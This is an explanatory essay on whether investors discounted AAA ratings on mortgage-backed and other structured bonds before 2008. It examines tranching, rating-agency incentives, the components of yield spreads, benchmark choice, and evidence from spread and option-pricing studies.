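# Whether bond investors discounted structured-finance credit ratings before 2008

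## How home loans became AAA bonds and what a bond's yield tells us

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The three leading agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Investors call the grades from AAA, the highest, down to BBB− "investment grade" and anything lower "speculative". The agencies built their business on rating companies, but by the 2000s much of their work was in structured finance, which means pooling loans and selling bonds with different priority claims on the pool's payments. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites a Fitch estimate that roughly 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

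Many of these bonds also paid more than company bonds with the same grade. One possible explanation is that investors never fully believed the ratings. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) come close to this view in a footnote to *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, writing that the higher yield "ought to provide a clue to the potential of higher risk". How good a clue the yield is depends on how the bonds were built, what the agencies meant by a rating, and what else affects a yield.

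### From a pool of loans to a AAA bond

Suppose an investment bank buys home loans worth $100 million and sells them to a trust, a legal shell set up only to own the loans. The trust pays for them by selling bonds, known as mortgage-backed securities (MBS). In a "pass-through" deal, every bond is an equal share in the pool, so all investors bear losses in proportion and the bonds are about as risky as the average loan. In a structured deal, the trust sells several classes of bond, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Say this trust sells $80 million of bonds rated AAA, $10 million rated BBB and $10 million rated B. Holders of the B bonds take the first losses, then holders of the BBB bonds. The AAA holders lose money only when both of the other classes have nothing left.

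| Loss on the pool | B holders lose | BBB holders lose | AAA holders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million (50%) | nothing | nothing |
| $15 million | $10 million (100%) | $5 million (50%) | nothing |
| $25 million | $10 million (100%) | $10 million (100%) | $5 million (6.25%) |

A tranche's subordination is the share of the deal that must be wiped out before the tranche loses anything. It is 20 percent for the AAA bonds, 10 percent for the BBB bonds and zero for the B bonds. The width of a tranche matters too. A $5 million loss to the BBB tranche costs its holders half their money, while the same loss to the AAA tranche costs its holders a sixteenth of theirs.

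Dividing a pool of loans into tranches redistributes the risk without reducing it. How much safer the top tranche becomes depends on whether the loans default separately or together. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two $1 bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of paying nothing. The bonds are pooled to back two $1 claims, a junior one that fails if either bond defaults and a senior one that fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time and the junior claim 19 percent. With a third such bond and a third claim, the safest claim fails 0.1 percent of the time and the middle one 2.8 percent, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the bonds. But if the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10 percent of the time, as often as a single bond. A AAA rating on a tranche therefore depends partly on an assumption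 about correlation, and home loans made in the same places in the same years are exposed to the same changes in house prices.

Real deals were more complicated than the $100 million example, but their proportions were similar. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, put the AAA share of a typical structured deal at 70 to 85 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann examine one deal, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which held $881 million of subprime mortgages, or loans to people with poor credit histories. New Century Financial had made the loans and Goldman Sachs arranged the deal. Just over 79 percent of it was AAA, with subordination of 20.65 percent. The tranche with a plain BBB rating made up 1.25 percent of the deal. Its holders would start losing principal once losses had used up the 3.90 percent of the deal beneath them, and would have nothing left at 5.15 percent. Surplus interest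 would absorb losses before any of the bonds did. The homeowners paid 8.30 percent interest on average, and after the trust had paid its bondholders, the loan servicer and the counterparty to an interest-rate swap, about 2.11 percent a year remained to cover losses.

Arrangers could also repeat the process. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a deal whose pool consists of bonds, loans or credit derivatives, and an ABS CDO repackages the tranches of other structured deals. Coval and colleagues simulated both rounds of tranching. They began with pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and gave the senior tranche of each pool 12 percent subordination, enough for a AAA. When they doubled the chance of default to 10 percent, the senior tranche's expected payoff fell by only 0.01 percent, though its rating dropped into the single-A range. Then they combined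 the middle tranches of forty such pools and tranched those again. One of the new bonds, ranking below the most senior tranche, also earned a AAA, but the same doubling halved its expected payoff. This bond depended far more than the first AAA bond on the agency's estimates being right.

### Who pays for the rating, and what the agency means by it

Until the early 1970s investors paid for ratings. Since then the agencies have charged the issuer, which in a structured deal means the arranger. The Committee on the Global Financial System, a forum of central banks, interviewed agencies and investors for *The role of ratings in structured finance* (2005). It reported that the arranger picked which agencies to approach, often drafted the deal with the agencies' own models, and then went back and forth with the analysts until the tranches reached the grades it wanted. If the arranger decided not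 to publish a rating, it paid a break-up fee instead.

The $100 million deal shows the conflict of interest. Suppose one agency will give a AAA with 20 percent subordination and another insists on 25 percent. Under the stricter agency, $5 million of bonds drops out of the AAA class and has to pay a higher rate of interest, so the arranger has an incentive to hire the more lenient agency. Rating shopping means seeking opinions from several agencies and publishing only the favourable ones. Agencies had reason to compete for this work because of the fees. Ashcraft and Schuermann report that S&P charged up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount issued for a corporate bond and up to 12 for a structured one, or up to $42,500 and $120,000 respectively on a $100 million issue.

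The Committee on the Global Financial System judged in 2005 that the conflict of interest was not materially worse in structured finance than in the rest of the ratings business. That judgement relied on the agencies' need to protect their reputations. It looks weaker given that in 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured finance and 32 percent from corporate bonds. Still, showing that ratings became more lenient during the boom requires separate evidence, because a motive to be generous does not prove that the agencies were.

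The reasons arrangers benefit from inflated ratings also affect how we should interpret bond yields. *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (Pagano and Volpin, 2010) gives three. Some investors may trust the ratings. Others may recognize the inflation but have to hold AAA bonds under regulations, at a time when such bonds are scarce. And some fund managers may have incentives to take risks even when the compensation is too low. Investors in the last two cases are not fooled, and they could have thoroughly doubted the ratings but still bought the bonds without demanding much extra yield.

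S&P's grade is a view on the probability of default, while Moody's is closer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost if default happens. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* includes the estimated financial loss in its definition of credit risk. Two bonds might each have a 2 percent chance of default, but holders of one would lose a tenth of their money in a default and holders of the other would lose all of it. The two bonds are equal on S&P's measure, but their expected losses are 0.2 percent and 2 percent. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, the distinction makes little practical difference for ordinary company debt because data on losses after default are so thin. It matters more for a narrow tranche, whose holders can lose everything soon after they begin to lose anything.

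Neither measure is a fair price. S&P Global states in its *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) that ratings do not indicate investment merit and are not absolute measures of default probability. In 2007, however, S&P was telling investors that a AAA company bond and a AAA securitized bond should have the same credit quality. Even if that had been true, the two bonds could have differed in value. The Committee on the Global Financial System compares a bond certain to pay 99 with one that has a 99 percent chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payment is the same, but most people would prefer the certain one.

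A bond's yield also depends on when the bond is likely to default. Coval and colleagues contrast a bond that defaults only if a hurricane strikes with one that defaults only if the stock market crashes. An agency could correctly give both the same rating. Investors can spread hurricane risk across a portfolio, so the hurricane bond need pay little more than enough to cover its expected loss. The crash bond defaults when its owner's shares have also fallen and perhaps their job is at risk, so investors will want a much higher yield to hold it. A senior tranche of a large, diversified pool of loans resembles the crash bond, because pooling averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers but leaves the risk of a general slump. We would therefore expect even investors who fully trusted the ratings to demand some extra yield on AAA tranches.

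### What goes into a yield spread

A bond's yield spread is the yield it pays above a reference rate, such as the yield on a US Treasury bond or LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks. As a rough sum:

yield spread = expected loss + risk premium + pay for illiquidity + pay for early-repayment risk ± regulatory effects

A rating bears most directly on expected loss, which is tiny for a AAA bond. In the Fitch data that Coval and colleagues reproduce, AAA company bonds defaulted at a rate of about 0.02 percent a year. If investors recover half their money after a default, the expected loss is about one basis point a year. The AAA tranches of GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2 paid between 7 and 24 basis points over LIBOR. If those tranches were as safe as their ratings implied, nearly all of the spread either compensated investors for something other than expected loss or resulted from the choice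 of LIBOR as the reference rate.

The risk premium is the yield beyond expected loss, which investors receive because losses tend to come in bad times. It is often larger than the expected loss itself, though nobody has measured it cleanly. In *The pricing of unexpected credit losses*, Amato and Remolona note that spreads on company bonds rated Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, have been about four times the expected loss. Economists call this the credit spread puzzle and usually explain it by taxes, illiquidity and the risk of recessions. Amato and Remolona find these explanations inadequate and attribute most of the gap to the fact that bond portfolios are never big enough to diversify away the damage from a few defaults. In *The credit spread puzzle* (2003), they use the CDO market as evidence that portfolios of the necessary size are unattainable. Berndt, Douglas, Duffie and Ferguson found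 in *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, published in the *Review of Finance*, that the premium also varies substantially over time and from bond to bond. The San Francisco Fed reported in *The Corporate Bond Credit Spread Puzzle* that researchers could explain less than half of the variation in corporate spreads. A gap of a few basis points is therefore weak evidence that investors distrusted a rating.

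Illiquidity is the difficulty of selling a bond quickly without cutting its price. A small tranche of a complicated deal has fewer potential buyers than a large company's bond, so investors want a higher yield for holding it, even if they are sure of getting their money back.

Mortgage bonds carry early-repayment risk, which hardly arises with ordinary company bonds. Homeowners tend to refinance when interest rates fall, so investors get their money back just when it will earn less elsewhere. Mortgage bonds with a government-linked guarantee show the effect most clearly, because their holders face almost no credit losses yet still earn a spread. Boyarchenko, Fuster and Lucca found that early-repayment risk explains the differences in spread among such bonds at a given time. Changes in those spreads over time mostly reflected another factor, which moves with the supply of mortgage bonds and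 with credit risk in other markets.

Regulation can widen or narrow a spread. Where rules let banks hold less capital against AAA bonds, or bar a pension fund from buying anything lower, the extra demand raises prices and lowers yields, which can hide investors' doubts. A spread also narrows when the benchmark yield rises. In *Compressed credit spreads and the quest for a risk-free rate* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements raised this possibility about company bonds, at a time when more companies, notably in France, had bonds yielding less than their government's.

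### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Strictly speaking, investors discount a rating when they demand a higher yield than they would if they trusted it. The claim that they did this before 2008 can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

Coval and colleagues say that many structured AAA bonds offered higher yields than AAA corporate bonds. Any item in the sum above could produce that gap, and so could the fact that each grade covers a range of risk. Pagano and Volpin point out that when an arranger can design a tranche to barely qualify for a grade, bonds will bunch at the weak end of it. A typical AAA tranche might then be a little riskier than a typical AAA corporate bond, even if every agency followed its own rules.

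To see whether yields separated good bonds from bad ones within a rating, we need to compare one AAA mortgage bond with another. Some of the large investors interviewed by the Committee on the Global Financial System said they looked for differences in risk within a rating band and traded on them. Spreads within the single GSAMP deal ranged from 7 to 24 basis points, but those tranches also differed in how soon their holders could expect repayment, so the range is not clear evidence that investors were pricing differences in risk. The average gap between mortgage bonds and corporate bonds can't show whether investors told good mortgage bonds from bad ones. If a carefully made pool and a reckless one both pay 20 basis points more than a AAA company, investors have charged for the category without distinguishing between the pools. If the careful pool instead pays 10 basis points less than the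 company and the reckless one 10 more, the average gap is zero even though investors have sorted the bonds correctly.

Investors might have been suspicious enough to ask for extra yield but still asked for too little, such as 20 basis points when they needed 60. Suppose the $80 million of AAA bonds in the earlier example pay 20 basis points more than a AAA company's bonds. That is $160,000 a year, or $800,000 over five years if no principal is repaid early. A $25 million loss on the pool costs the AAA holders $5 million, so the extra yield covers the expected cost of such a loss only if its probability over the five years is below 16 percent. The break-even probability is lower if investors also want a premium for losses that arrive in a slump.

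Coval and colleagues argue that senior tranches paid more than company bonds of the same grade but still much too little for their risk. They make the detailed case in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), which found that the tranches paid far less than other investments with similar payoffs. The paper compares the tranches' yields with what an investor could have earned by selling insurance against a market crash through stock options, so the size of the shortfall depends on whether that comparison is fair. Even an adequate yield would not prove that buyers doubted the rating. A buyer who trusted it could have received an extra 20 basis points because the bond was hard to sell, and then come out ahead if the pool did well.

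## Measuring the extra yield on AAA mortgage bonds

The evidence indicates that some types of AAA mortgage bonds paid more than AAA company bonds in some years. This has to be established before the extra yield can be explained, and the gaps are small enough that a careless choice of benchmark can make a higher yield look like a lower one.

### Choosing the yield and the benchmark

Researchers can measure a bond's yield at issue or from its later prices. *A Comparative Analysis of Ex Ante Credit Spreads* (Marques and Pinto, 2020) uses yields at issue to compare 9,217 European structured bonds with 15,308 corporate ones. Marques and Pinto chose them because later prices for structured bonds usually come from dealers' quotes or from pricing matrices, which estimate a bond's price from those of similar bonds. If a matrix treats bonds with the same rating as similar, it will give them much the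 same yield whatever investors think of them. Later prices may also be missing. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) has spreads at issue for 65,895 tranches of US mortgage bonds sold from 2000 to 2006, but price histories for only 9,299, because its data provider covered only the larger deals. However, yields at issue reflect opinion on a single day, so we can't use them to find out whether the buyers of a 2005 bond had changed their minds by early 2007.

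The next choice is what to subtract from the yield. For tranches with a floating interest rate, He and colleagues used the fixed mark-up over the reference rate, such as one-month LIBOR, as the spread. For other tranches, they took the initial coupon and subtracted the yield on a Treasury bond with a maturity close to the tranche's weighted-average life, which is the average time investors wait to get their principal back. The two kinds of spread are not directly comparable. LIBOR is normally higher than the Treasury yield for the same period, because banks are riskier borrowers than the US government, so the same bond has a larger spread over Treasuries than over LIBOR. This problem is especially serious when comparing mortgage bonds with corporate bonds, because 82.7 percent of corporate bonds in the European sample paid a fixed rate, against 4.7 percent of MBS.

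Average life is a better guide to a mortgage bond's maturity than the date of its last possible payment, because homeowners move or refinance long before their loans run out. The European MBS had an average final maturity of 35.6 years, compared with 7.8 years for the corporate bonds, but the average life of the US tranches was only 5.6 years. Hu (2007), in *The Relationship Between Issuance Spreads and Credit Performance of Structured Finance Securities*, compared every fixed-rate tranche with the five-year swap rate, regardless of its expected life. (A swap rate is the fixed rate that a bank will exchange for LIBOR over a given period.) For example, if a tranche with a two-year life yields 5.15 percent when the two-year swap rate is 4.95 percent and the five-year rate is 5.25 percent, it pays 20 basis points over the rate for its own maturity, but Hu's method gives it a spread of minus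 10. Hu believed that better measures would leave the paper's conclusions unchanged, but an error of 30 basis points matters here because it is larger than the whole spread on many AAA tranches.

This example uses invented but realistic numbers. A AAA mortgage tranche with a five-year average life pays LIBOR plus 20 basis points. On the same day and in the same currency, a AAA company sells a five-year bond that yields 5.20 percent, and the five-year swap rate is 5.25 percent. The tranche's owner could convert its floating rate to a fixed one by entering a swap, paying LIBOR and receiving 5.25 percent. With the extra 20 basis points from the tranche, the owner would earn a fixed 5.45 percent, which is 25 basis points more than the corporate bond yields.

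| Method | Spread on mortgage bond | Spread on company bond | Apparent extra yield on mortgage bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spread as dealers quote it (LIBOR for one, Treasury for the other) | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Both over the five-year Treasury | 65 | 40 | +25 |
| Both over the five-year swap rate | 20 | −5 | +25 |
| Mortgage bond against an index of 30-year AAA company bonds yielding 5.60 percent, both over the five-year Treasury | 65 | 80 | −15 |

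The second and third methods agree because each uses one benchmark for both bonds. The first and last methods produce a discount where there is really a premium.

Marques and Pinto made this kind of conversion for each floating-rate bond in their sample, using the swap rate for the bond's maturity and currency on the day of issue. They then measured the spread over a government bond in the same currency and adjusted it for the borrower's option to repay early.

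### What European investors received

In Marques and Pinto's sample, the average spread from 2000 to 2016 was 103.9 basis points for MBS and 173.4 for corporate bonds, so mortgage bonds appear to have paid far less. Much of the difference arises because a larger share of the MBS were issued before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, when spreads were lower. The averages were 85.2 for MBS and 83.7 for corporate bonds before the bankruptcy, and 142.9 and 236.0 afterwards. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the MBS, but only about two-fifths of the corporate bonds, were issued before the bankruptcy. Ratings also differed, with an average of AA− for MBS and A for corporate bonds.

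Comparing only AAA bonds removes the difference in ratings. The median AAA CDO in the sample paid 54.7 basis points and the median AAA corporate bond paid 45.7. On the $80 million AAA class in the earlier example, the 9-basis-point gap is worth $72,000 a year. The median AAA mortgage bond paid less than the median AAA corporate bond over the whole period, but more among bonds issued from 2005 to 2008.

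Marques and Pinto then used regressions to compare bonds with the same rating, controlling for maturity, size, the issuer's country, market volatility and several other factors. The table gives their results for AAA bonds. ABS here means bonds backed by assets other than mortgages, such as consumer or business loans.

| AAA bonds compared with AAA corporate bonds | Issued 2000–2016 | Issued 2005–2008 |
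|---|---|---|
| MBS | No significant difference | Paid more |
| CDOs | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| ABS | Paid less | No significant difference |

Only one of the six comparisons supports the premise. CDOs showed a clearer premium at lower grades. Over the whole period, they paid significantly more than corporate bonds at six of the investment-grade ratings below AAA.

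Marques and Pinto's positive result for mortgage bonds shows that AAA bonds carried a premium at some point in 2005–2008, but it doesn't establish that investors demanded one in 2005 or 2006, when they could still have avoided the losses. The window includes more than a year of crisis. Pagano and Volpin note that in June 2007 even the AAA version of the ABX, an index based on the cost of insuring subprime mortgage bonds against default, fell substantially. Anyone buying a new mortgage bond after that had good reason to ask for more yield. Marques and Pinto control for the year of issue, but this only removes changes that affected all bonds equally, and the panic was worst in structured finance.

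The American market may have been different. Cornaggia and colleagues reported in 2017 that US structured bonds offered higher yields than corporate bonds with the same ratings, which Marques and Pinto contrast with their own findings. They also note that Europe had no equivalent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that supported securitization in the United States. Marques and Pinto's MBS category combines home loans with commercial mortgages, so their results don't show whether the premium applied to prime home loans, riskier ones or both.

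### American spreads and the missing AAA companies

In 2006, the AAA tranches of the US subprime deal GSAMP paid 7 to 24 basis points over LIBOR. AAA bonds backed by commercial property loans paid about as much as the top of that range. According to Asset Securitization Report's *CMBS* (2005), a trade-press article, the safest class of one newly priced deal paid 21 basis points over swaps, while older-style AAA bonds paid 23.

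To calculate the premium over corporate debt from these spreads, we need to know what a AAA company paid to borrow for the same length of time. A tranche that paid 24 basis points over LIBOR offered a premium of 10 basis points if the company paid 14 over LIBOR, and none if the company also paid 24. The premium could exceed 24 basis points only if the company borrowed below LIBOR.

Very few companies had AAA ratings, which limits any comparison between the yields of AAA mortgage bonds and AAA corporate bonds. Pagano and Volpin quote Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said that in January 2008 there were 12 AAA companies in the world and 64,000 AAA structured instruments. These figures somewhat overstate the imbalance because they compare companies with individual securities, and one company can have many bonds outstanding. But an average yield for AAA companies still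 depends on about a dozen borrowers, so it can change when an agency downgrades one of them, even if no bond's yield has moved.

Scarcity might also have lowered the yields on the company bonds. Suppose some investors gave up 10 basis points of yield to lend to top-rated companies in particular. AAA mortgage bonds would then seem to pay 10 basis points extra, even if everyone who bought them trusted the ratings completely. Scarcity affects the European comparison less, since 9 percent of the investment-grade corporate bonds in that sample were AAA. But financial firms, often banks, issued just over half of the sample's corporate bonds by value.

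Using a published index of AAA corporate bonds as the benchmark introduces the maturity problem in the last row of the first table. Moody's AAA corporate yield is an average for long-dated bonds, whereas mortgage tranches often have lives of only a few years. Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, used Moody's yields as the benchmark for AAA and AA commercial mortgage bonds, most of whose underlying loans ran for about ten years. When long-term interest rates move differently from ten-year rates, the gap between the mortgage bond yield and the Moody's yield changes even if investors' views of credit risk don't. For BBB bonds, they used a different provider's corporate yields, so part of the contrast between the high and low grades could come from the change of benchmark.

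Stanton and Wallace found that yields on AAA and AA commercial mortgage bonds fell substantially relative to corporate yields between 2002 and 2006, after a cut in the capital that banks had to hold against them. Yields on BBB bonds did not fall in the same way. The paper's chart starts every series at zero, so it shows how the yield gaps changed but not how large they were. A fall of 40 basis points would look the same whether the premium on AAA mortgage bonds went from 60 basis points to 20 or from 20 to minus 20. The chart is good evidence that any premium shrank, but it doesn't show whether mortgage bonds still yielded more than corporate bonds in 2006.

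The label "AAA CMBS" also changed meaning partway through the boom. In late 2004, arrangers began to divide the AAA part of each deal into senior and junior tranches, so the trade-press article gave separate spreads for older-style bonds and for the new senior class. A series that switched from the older bonds to the new senior class would fall by a couple of basis points just because the newer bonds had more protection.

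A bigger mistake is to apply an average over all ratings to AAA bonds. The mean spread at issuance in He and colleagues' US sample was 147 basis points and the median was 120, several times the spread on the AAA tranches of the GSAMP deal. The sample includes tranches of every rating, and the mean counts a small, risky tranche as much as a large, safe one. AAA tranches made up about 60 percent of the sample by number but about 90 percent by dollar amount.

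We can see the effect in the earlier $100 million deal. Suppose the $80 million of AAA bonds pay a spread of 20 basis points, the $10 million of BBB bonds pay 150 and the $10 million of B bonds pay 400. The simple average of the three spreads is 190 basis points. Weighted by the money invested, the average is 71, which is still more than three times the AAA spread. The 147-point figure also mixes spreads over LIBOR with spreads over Treasury yields. It suits He and colleagues' test of whether large issuers paid more than small ones, but we can learn little from it about how investors priced a AAA rating.

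### Spreads during the boom

Spreads in commercial property narrowed as the boom went on. We might expect them to have widened if investors had been growing more suspicious of mortgage bonds. Stanton and Wallace report that AAA yields fell relative to corporate ones, and that the average interest rate on the underlying loans dropped from 2.37 percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield in 2000 to 1.35 points above it in 2006. The loans hadn't changed much on the usual measures. The average loan was 67 percent of the property's value in 2000 and 68 percent in 2006, and the properties' income covered the debt payments slightly better at the end than at the beginning. But the agencies allowed the subordination beneath the AAA bonds to shrink year after year, so buyers were accepting less extra yield for bonds with less protection.

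Investors also demanded less extra yield for accepting a lower rating. Asset Securitization Report put the difference in spread between AAA and AA commercial mortgage bonds at 6 basis points in 2005, compared with an average of 7 over the previous year and 9 over the previous three years. Spreads on new BBB bonds did not narrow as easily, which an analyst at RBS Greenwich Capital attributed to thin credit support at a time of growing worry about lending standards. This suggests that some investors had noticed these risks, but that the risks affected the yields they demanded on lower-rated bonds more than on higher-rated ones.

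For home loans, the best evidence on pricing comes from the rates that borrowers paid. *The Mortgage Rate Conundrum* (Justiniano, Primiceri and Tambalotti, 2017) studies loans that arrangers had packaged into MBS without a government-linked guarantee. The average rate on these loans was more than 4.5 percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield in 2001 and only about 2.5 points above it after 2004. A change in the kinds of loans that lenders were making could explain this fall, so the paper predicts the rate on each of about 11 million loans from the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the type of contract, whether the borrower had documented their income, and conditions in the Treasury market. It then compares actual rates with these predictions.

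In the summer of 2003, mortgage rates fell about 80 basis points relative to the prediction. This happened because long-term Treasury yields rose by more than a percentage point in the weeks after the Federal Reserve's June meeting and mortgage rates barely followed, not because lenders suddenly cut their rates. The gap was largest for subprime loans and closed only around 2006. It was smaller, and opened less abruptly, for loans that banks kept or sold to the government-sponsored companies. A change in the mix of loans doesn't explain the gap, since the result was almost the same when Justiniano and colleagues held the shares of 18 types of loan at their earlier levels.

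Several measures of loan quality worsened over the same years. The share of borrowers who fully documented their income fell from 73 percent in 2000 to 47 percent in 2006, while the share of interest-only loans rose from 1 percent to 27 percent. The average credit score rose from 625 to 653, so a buyer who looked only at scores would have seen an improvement. But Justiniano and colleagues found that delinquencies began to climb for loans made after mid-2003, even after controlling for loan and borrower characteristics and economic conditions. Credit became cheap relative to Treasuries at almost exactly the time lenders began making these worse-performing loans.

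Mortgages could have been cheap without bond investors accepting lower spreads, because the lower rates could have reduced the surplus interest that absorbs early losses. That surplus was about 2.11 percent a year in the GSAMP deal. If lenders had charged 80 basis points less and the bonds had paid the same, it would have shrunk to about 1.31 percent, leaving bondholders with less protection for the same spread. Justiniano and colleagues emphasize the role of lenders, who kept rates low to maintain their volume of business after a wave of refinancing ended in July 2003. They also used the Treasury market as their benchmark, so the 80 basis points don't show whether mortgage bonds became expensive relative to corporate bonds.

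A steady AAA spread on bonds backed by deteriorating home loans could have been reasonable if additional subordination offset the additional risk. In He and colleagues' sample, the average AAA share of a deal fell from 92 percent in 2000–2003 to 88 percent in 2004–2006 for the largest issuers, and from 90 to 86 percent for the rest. AAA holders in the later deals therefore had more subordination beneath them on average, whereas subordination fell in commercial property deals.

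## Separating doubt about ratings from other reasons for a higher yield

The premium on AAA mortgage bonds was probably a few tens of basis points at most. Recession risk, illiquidity or early repayment could each account for much of it, even if investors trusted the ratings completely.

### Two bonds with the same rating

Suppose interest rates are zero and two bonds each promise to pay $100 in a year. Each has a 1 percent chance of default, and the holder loses $50 if it defaults. The expected loss on each bond is 50 cents, so both should get the same rating whether the agency measures default probability or expected loss.

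The first bond's chance of default does not depend on the economy. Losses are predictable for an investor who holds many similar bonds, so the bond's fair price is $99.50, a discount of 0.5 percent. The second bond can default only in a recession. A recession has a 10 percent probability, and the bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting if one happens, so its overall chance of default is 1 percent.

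To price the second bond, we need to know what people will pay for money in a recession. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is a recession costs 25 cents, even though it pays out only 10 cents on average. People accept this price because money is worth more to them in bad times. A contract that pays $1 if there is no recession must then cost 75 cents, since the two contracts together pay $1 for certain. Economists call these state prices. The fair discounts on the two bonds are:

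- Independent bond: (0.25 + 0.75) × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.5 percent
- Recession bond: 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1.25 percent

The discounts differ by 75 basis points, although the bonds have the same rating and everyone believes it.

Real companies fall between the two. Suppose a company has a 0.5 percent chance of default in a normal year and a 5.5 percent chance in a recession, so its overall chance is again 1 percent. The fair discount on its bond is (0.75 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.055) × 0.50, or 0.875 percent. If the recession bond stands in for a senior tranche, the tranche should pay 37.5 basis points more than the company's bond.

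These numbers are much too large for AAA bonds, because such risk premiums scale with expected loss. If the expected loss is one basis point a year, a spread of 2.5 times that amount includes a premium of only 1.5 basis points. But a AAA tranche should fail only in a slump far worse than an ordinary recession, and insurance against such a slump may cost much more relative to its probability. If insurance that pays a dollar in a depression costs ten times the probability of a depression, one basis point of expected loss justifies ten basis points of spread, but the actual cost of that insurance is hard to determine.

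### Using stock options to price bad times

Coval and colleagues tried to do this in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*. They first proved a result about adding bonds to a pool while adjusting the subordination to keep a tranche's overall chance of default the same. The bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so the tranche becomes less likely to fail in good times and more likely to fail in bad ones. Its fair price falls, but its rating doesn't change. With a large enough pool, the tranche fails only in the worst outcomes, and no other bond with the same default probability is worth less. An arranger selling to investors who look only at ratings would want to make this bond.

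They used the CDX, an index of credit default swaps on 125 investment-grade US companies, to test whether investors charged for this risk. A credit default swap is insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, called a spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Dealers also traded tranches of the index. Someone who sold protection on the 7–10 percent tranche paid nothing until losses on the index reached 7 percent and lost the full amount insured once they reached 10 percent, much like the owner of a bond with 7 percent subordination. The data ran from September 2004 to September 2007.

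The first step was to extract state prices from options on the S&P 500 stock index. A call option pays the amount by which the index finishes above a chosen level, called the strike. Suppose the index stands at 100, and an investor buys one call with a strike of 79, sells two with a strike of 80 and buys one with a strike of 81. The package pays $1 if the index finishes at exactly 80, and nothing if it finishes at or below 79 or at or above 81. Its cost is roughly the price of a dollar that arrives only if the market has fallen by a fifth. Repeating this at every strike gives a price for every outcome. In continuous form, the state price at level K is the second derivative of the call price C with respect to the strike:

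q(K) = ∂²C/∂K²

Coval and colleagues had quotes from Citigroup for five-year options with strikes between 70 and 130 percent of the futures price. They fitted a smooth curve to these quotes and extended it to cover deeper falls.

Next, they estimated how many companies would default at each level of the market. They treated all 125 companies as identical and assumed that a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts at the end of five years. The value of the assets depends on the stock market and on the company's own luck, which follows a normal distribution. The chance of default for a given market outcome m is then:

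p(m) = Φ( [ln(D/A) − rT − βm] / (σ√T) )

Here D is the company's debt, A is the current value of its assets, r is the riskless interest rate and T is five years. β is the sensitivity of the assets to the market, σ is the size of company-specific swings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outcome m is the logarithm of the market's final level divided by its futures price, so a bad five years makes m negative and raises p. The values of D/A, β and σ chosen for each day reproduce the spread on the whole index, an average share-price beta of one and a correlation of 0.2 between companies' share returns.

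Finally, they simulated the 125 companies 10,000 times at each market level and calculated the average payoff on each tranche. They multiplied each average by the state price for that market level and added up the results to get a fair price for each tranche, which they converted into a spread.

The model's fair spreads on the senior tranches were far above the actual ones. Coval and colleagues estimated that an investor in a AAA tranche of the index could have earned four to five times the spread by taking comparable risks in the options market. A simpler calculation using put options, which pay out when the market falls below their strike, gave almost the same answer. Selling one put and buying another with a lower strike creates losses over much the same range of market falls as a senior tranche. The lowest tranche, which absorbs the first 3 percent of losses, instead paid more than the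 model required.

They also found that the tranches above the lowest one paid slightly more than company bonds with similar expected losses. An investor who compared yields by rating would have thought these tranches were a good deal. If the paper is right, a bond can pay more than others with the same rating even if its buyers overlook most of its risk.

These results might depend on market crashes so deep that nobody had quoted a price for them. Coval and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation as if insurance against a market fall of more than 60 percent were free. The tranches between 3 and 15 percent still paid too little. They also found no set of option prices that would make their model fit both the index and its tranches. They concluded that either the tranches were mispriced or both stock options and company bonds were.

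### Sudden defaults and the missing mispricing

Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options*, found this conclusion puzzling. Hedge funds and large investment banks traded these tranches actively, and many of them also traded stock options. If the conclusion were right, these firms would have had to miss both the overpriced senior tranches and the underpriced bottom one. The paper's main objection is to how Coval and colleagues modelled company defaults.

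Investors could buy protection on the index for anything from one to five years, and the spreads at different maturities show when they expected defaults to happen. Coval and colleagues matched only the five-year spread. An earlier version of the reply, *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity S&P 500 Index Options* (2010), used their option data and showed what happens to the other maturities when companies' values mostly drift and nothing sudden happens to any one company:

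| Average spread on the index, in basis points | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 13 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 45 |
| Model without company-specific jumps | 0 | 3 | 13 | 28 | 45 |

In the model, a sound company's assets need time to drift down to the level where it defaults, so almost no defaults occur in the first two years and too many occur in the last two. The actual spreads suggest that investors also feared that healthy companies could collapse suddenly. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues added company-specific jumps to the model, each big enough to cause a default, and chose their frequency to match the spreads at all five maturities.

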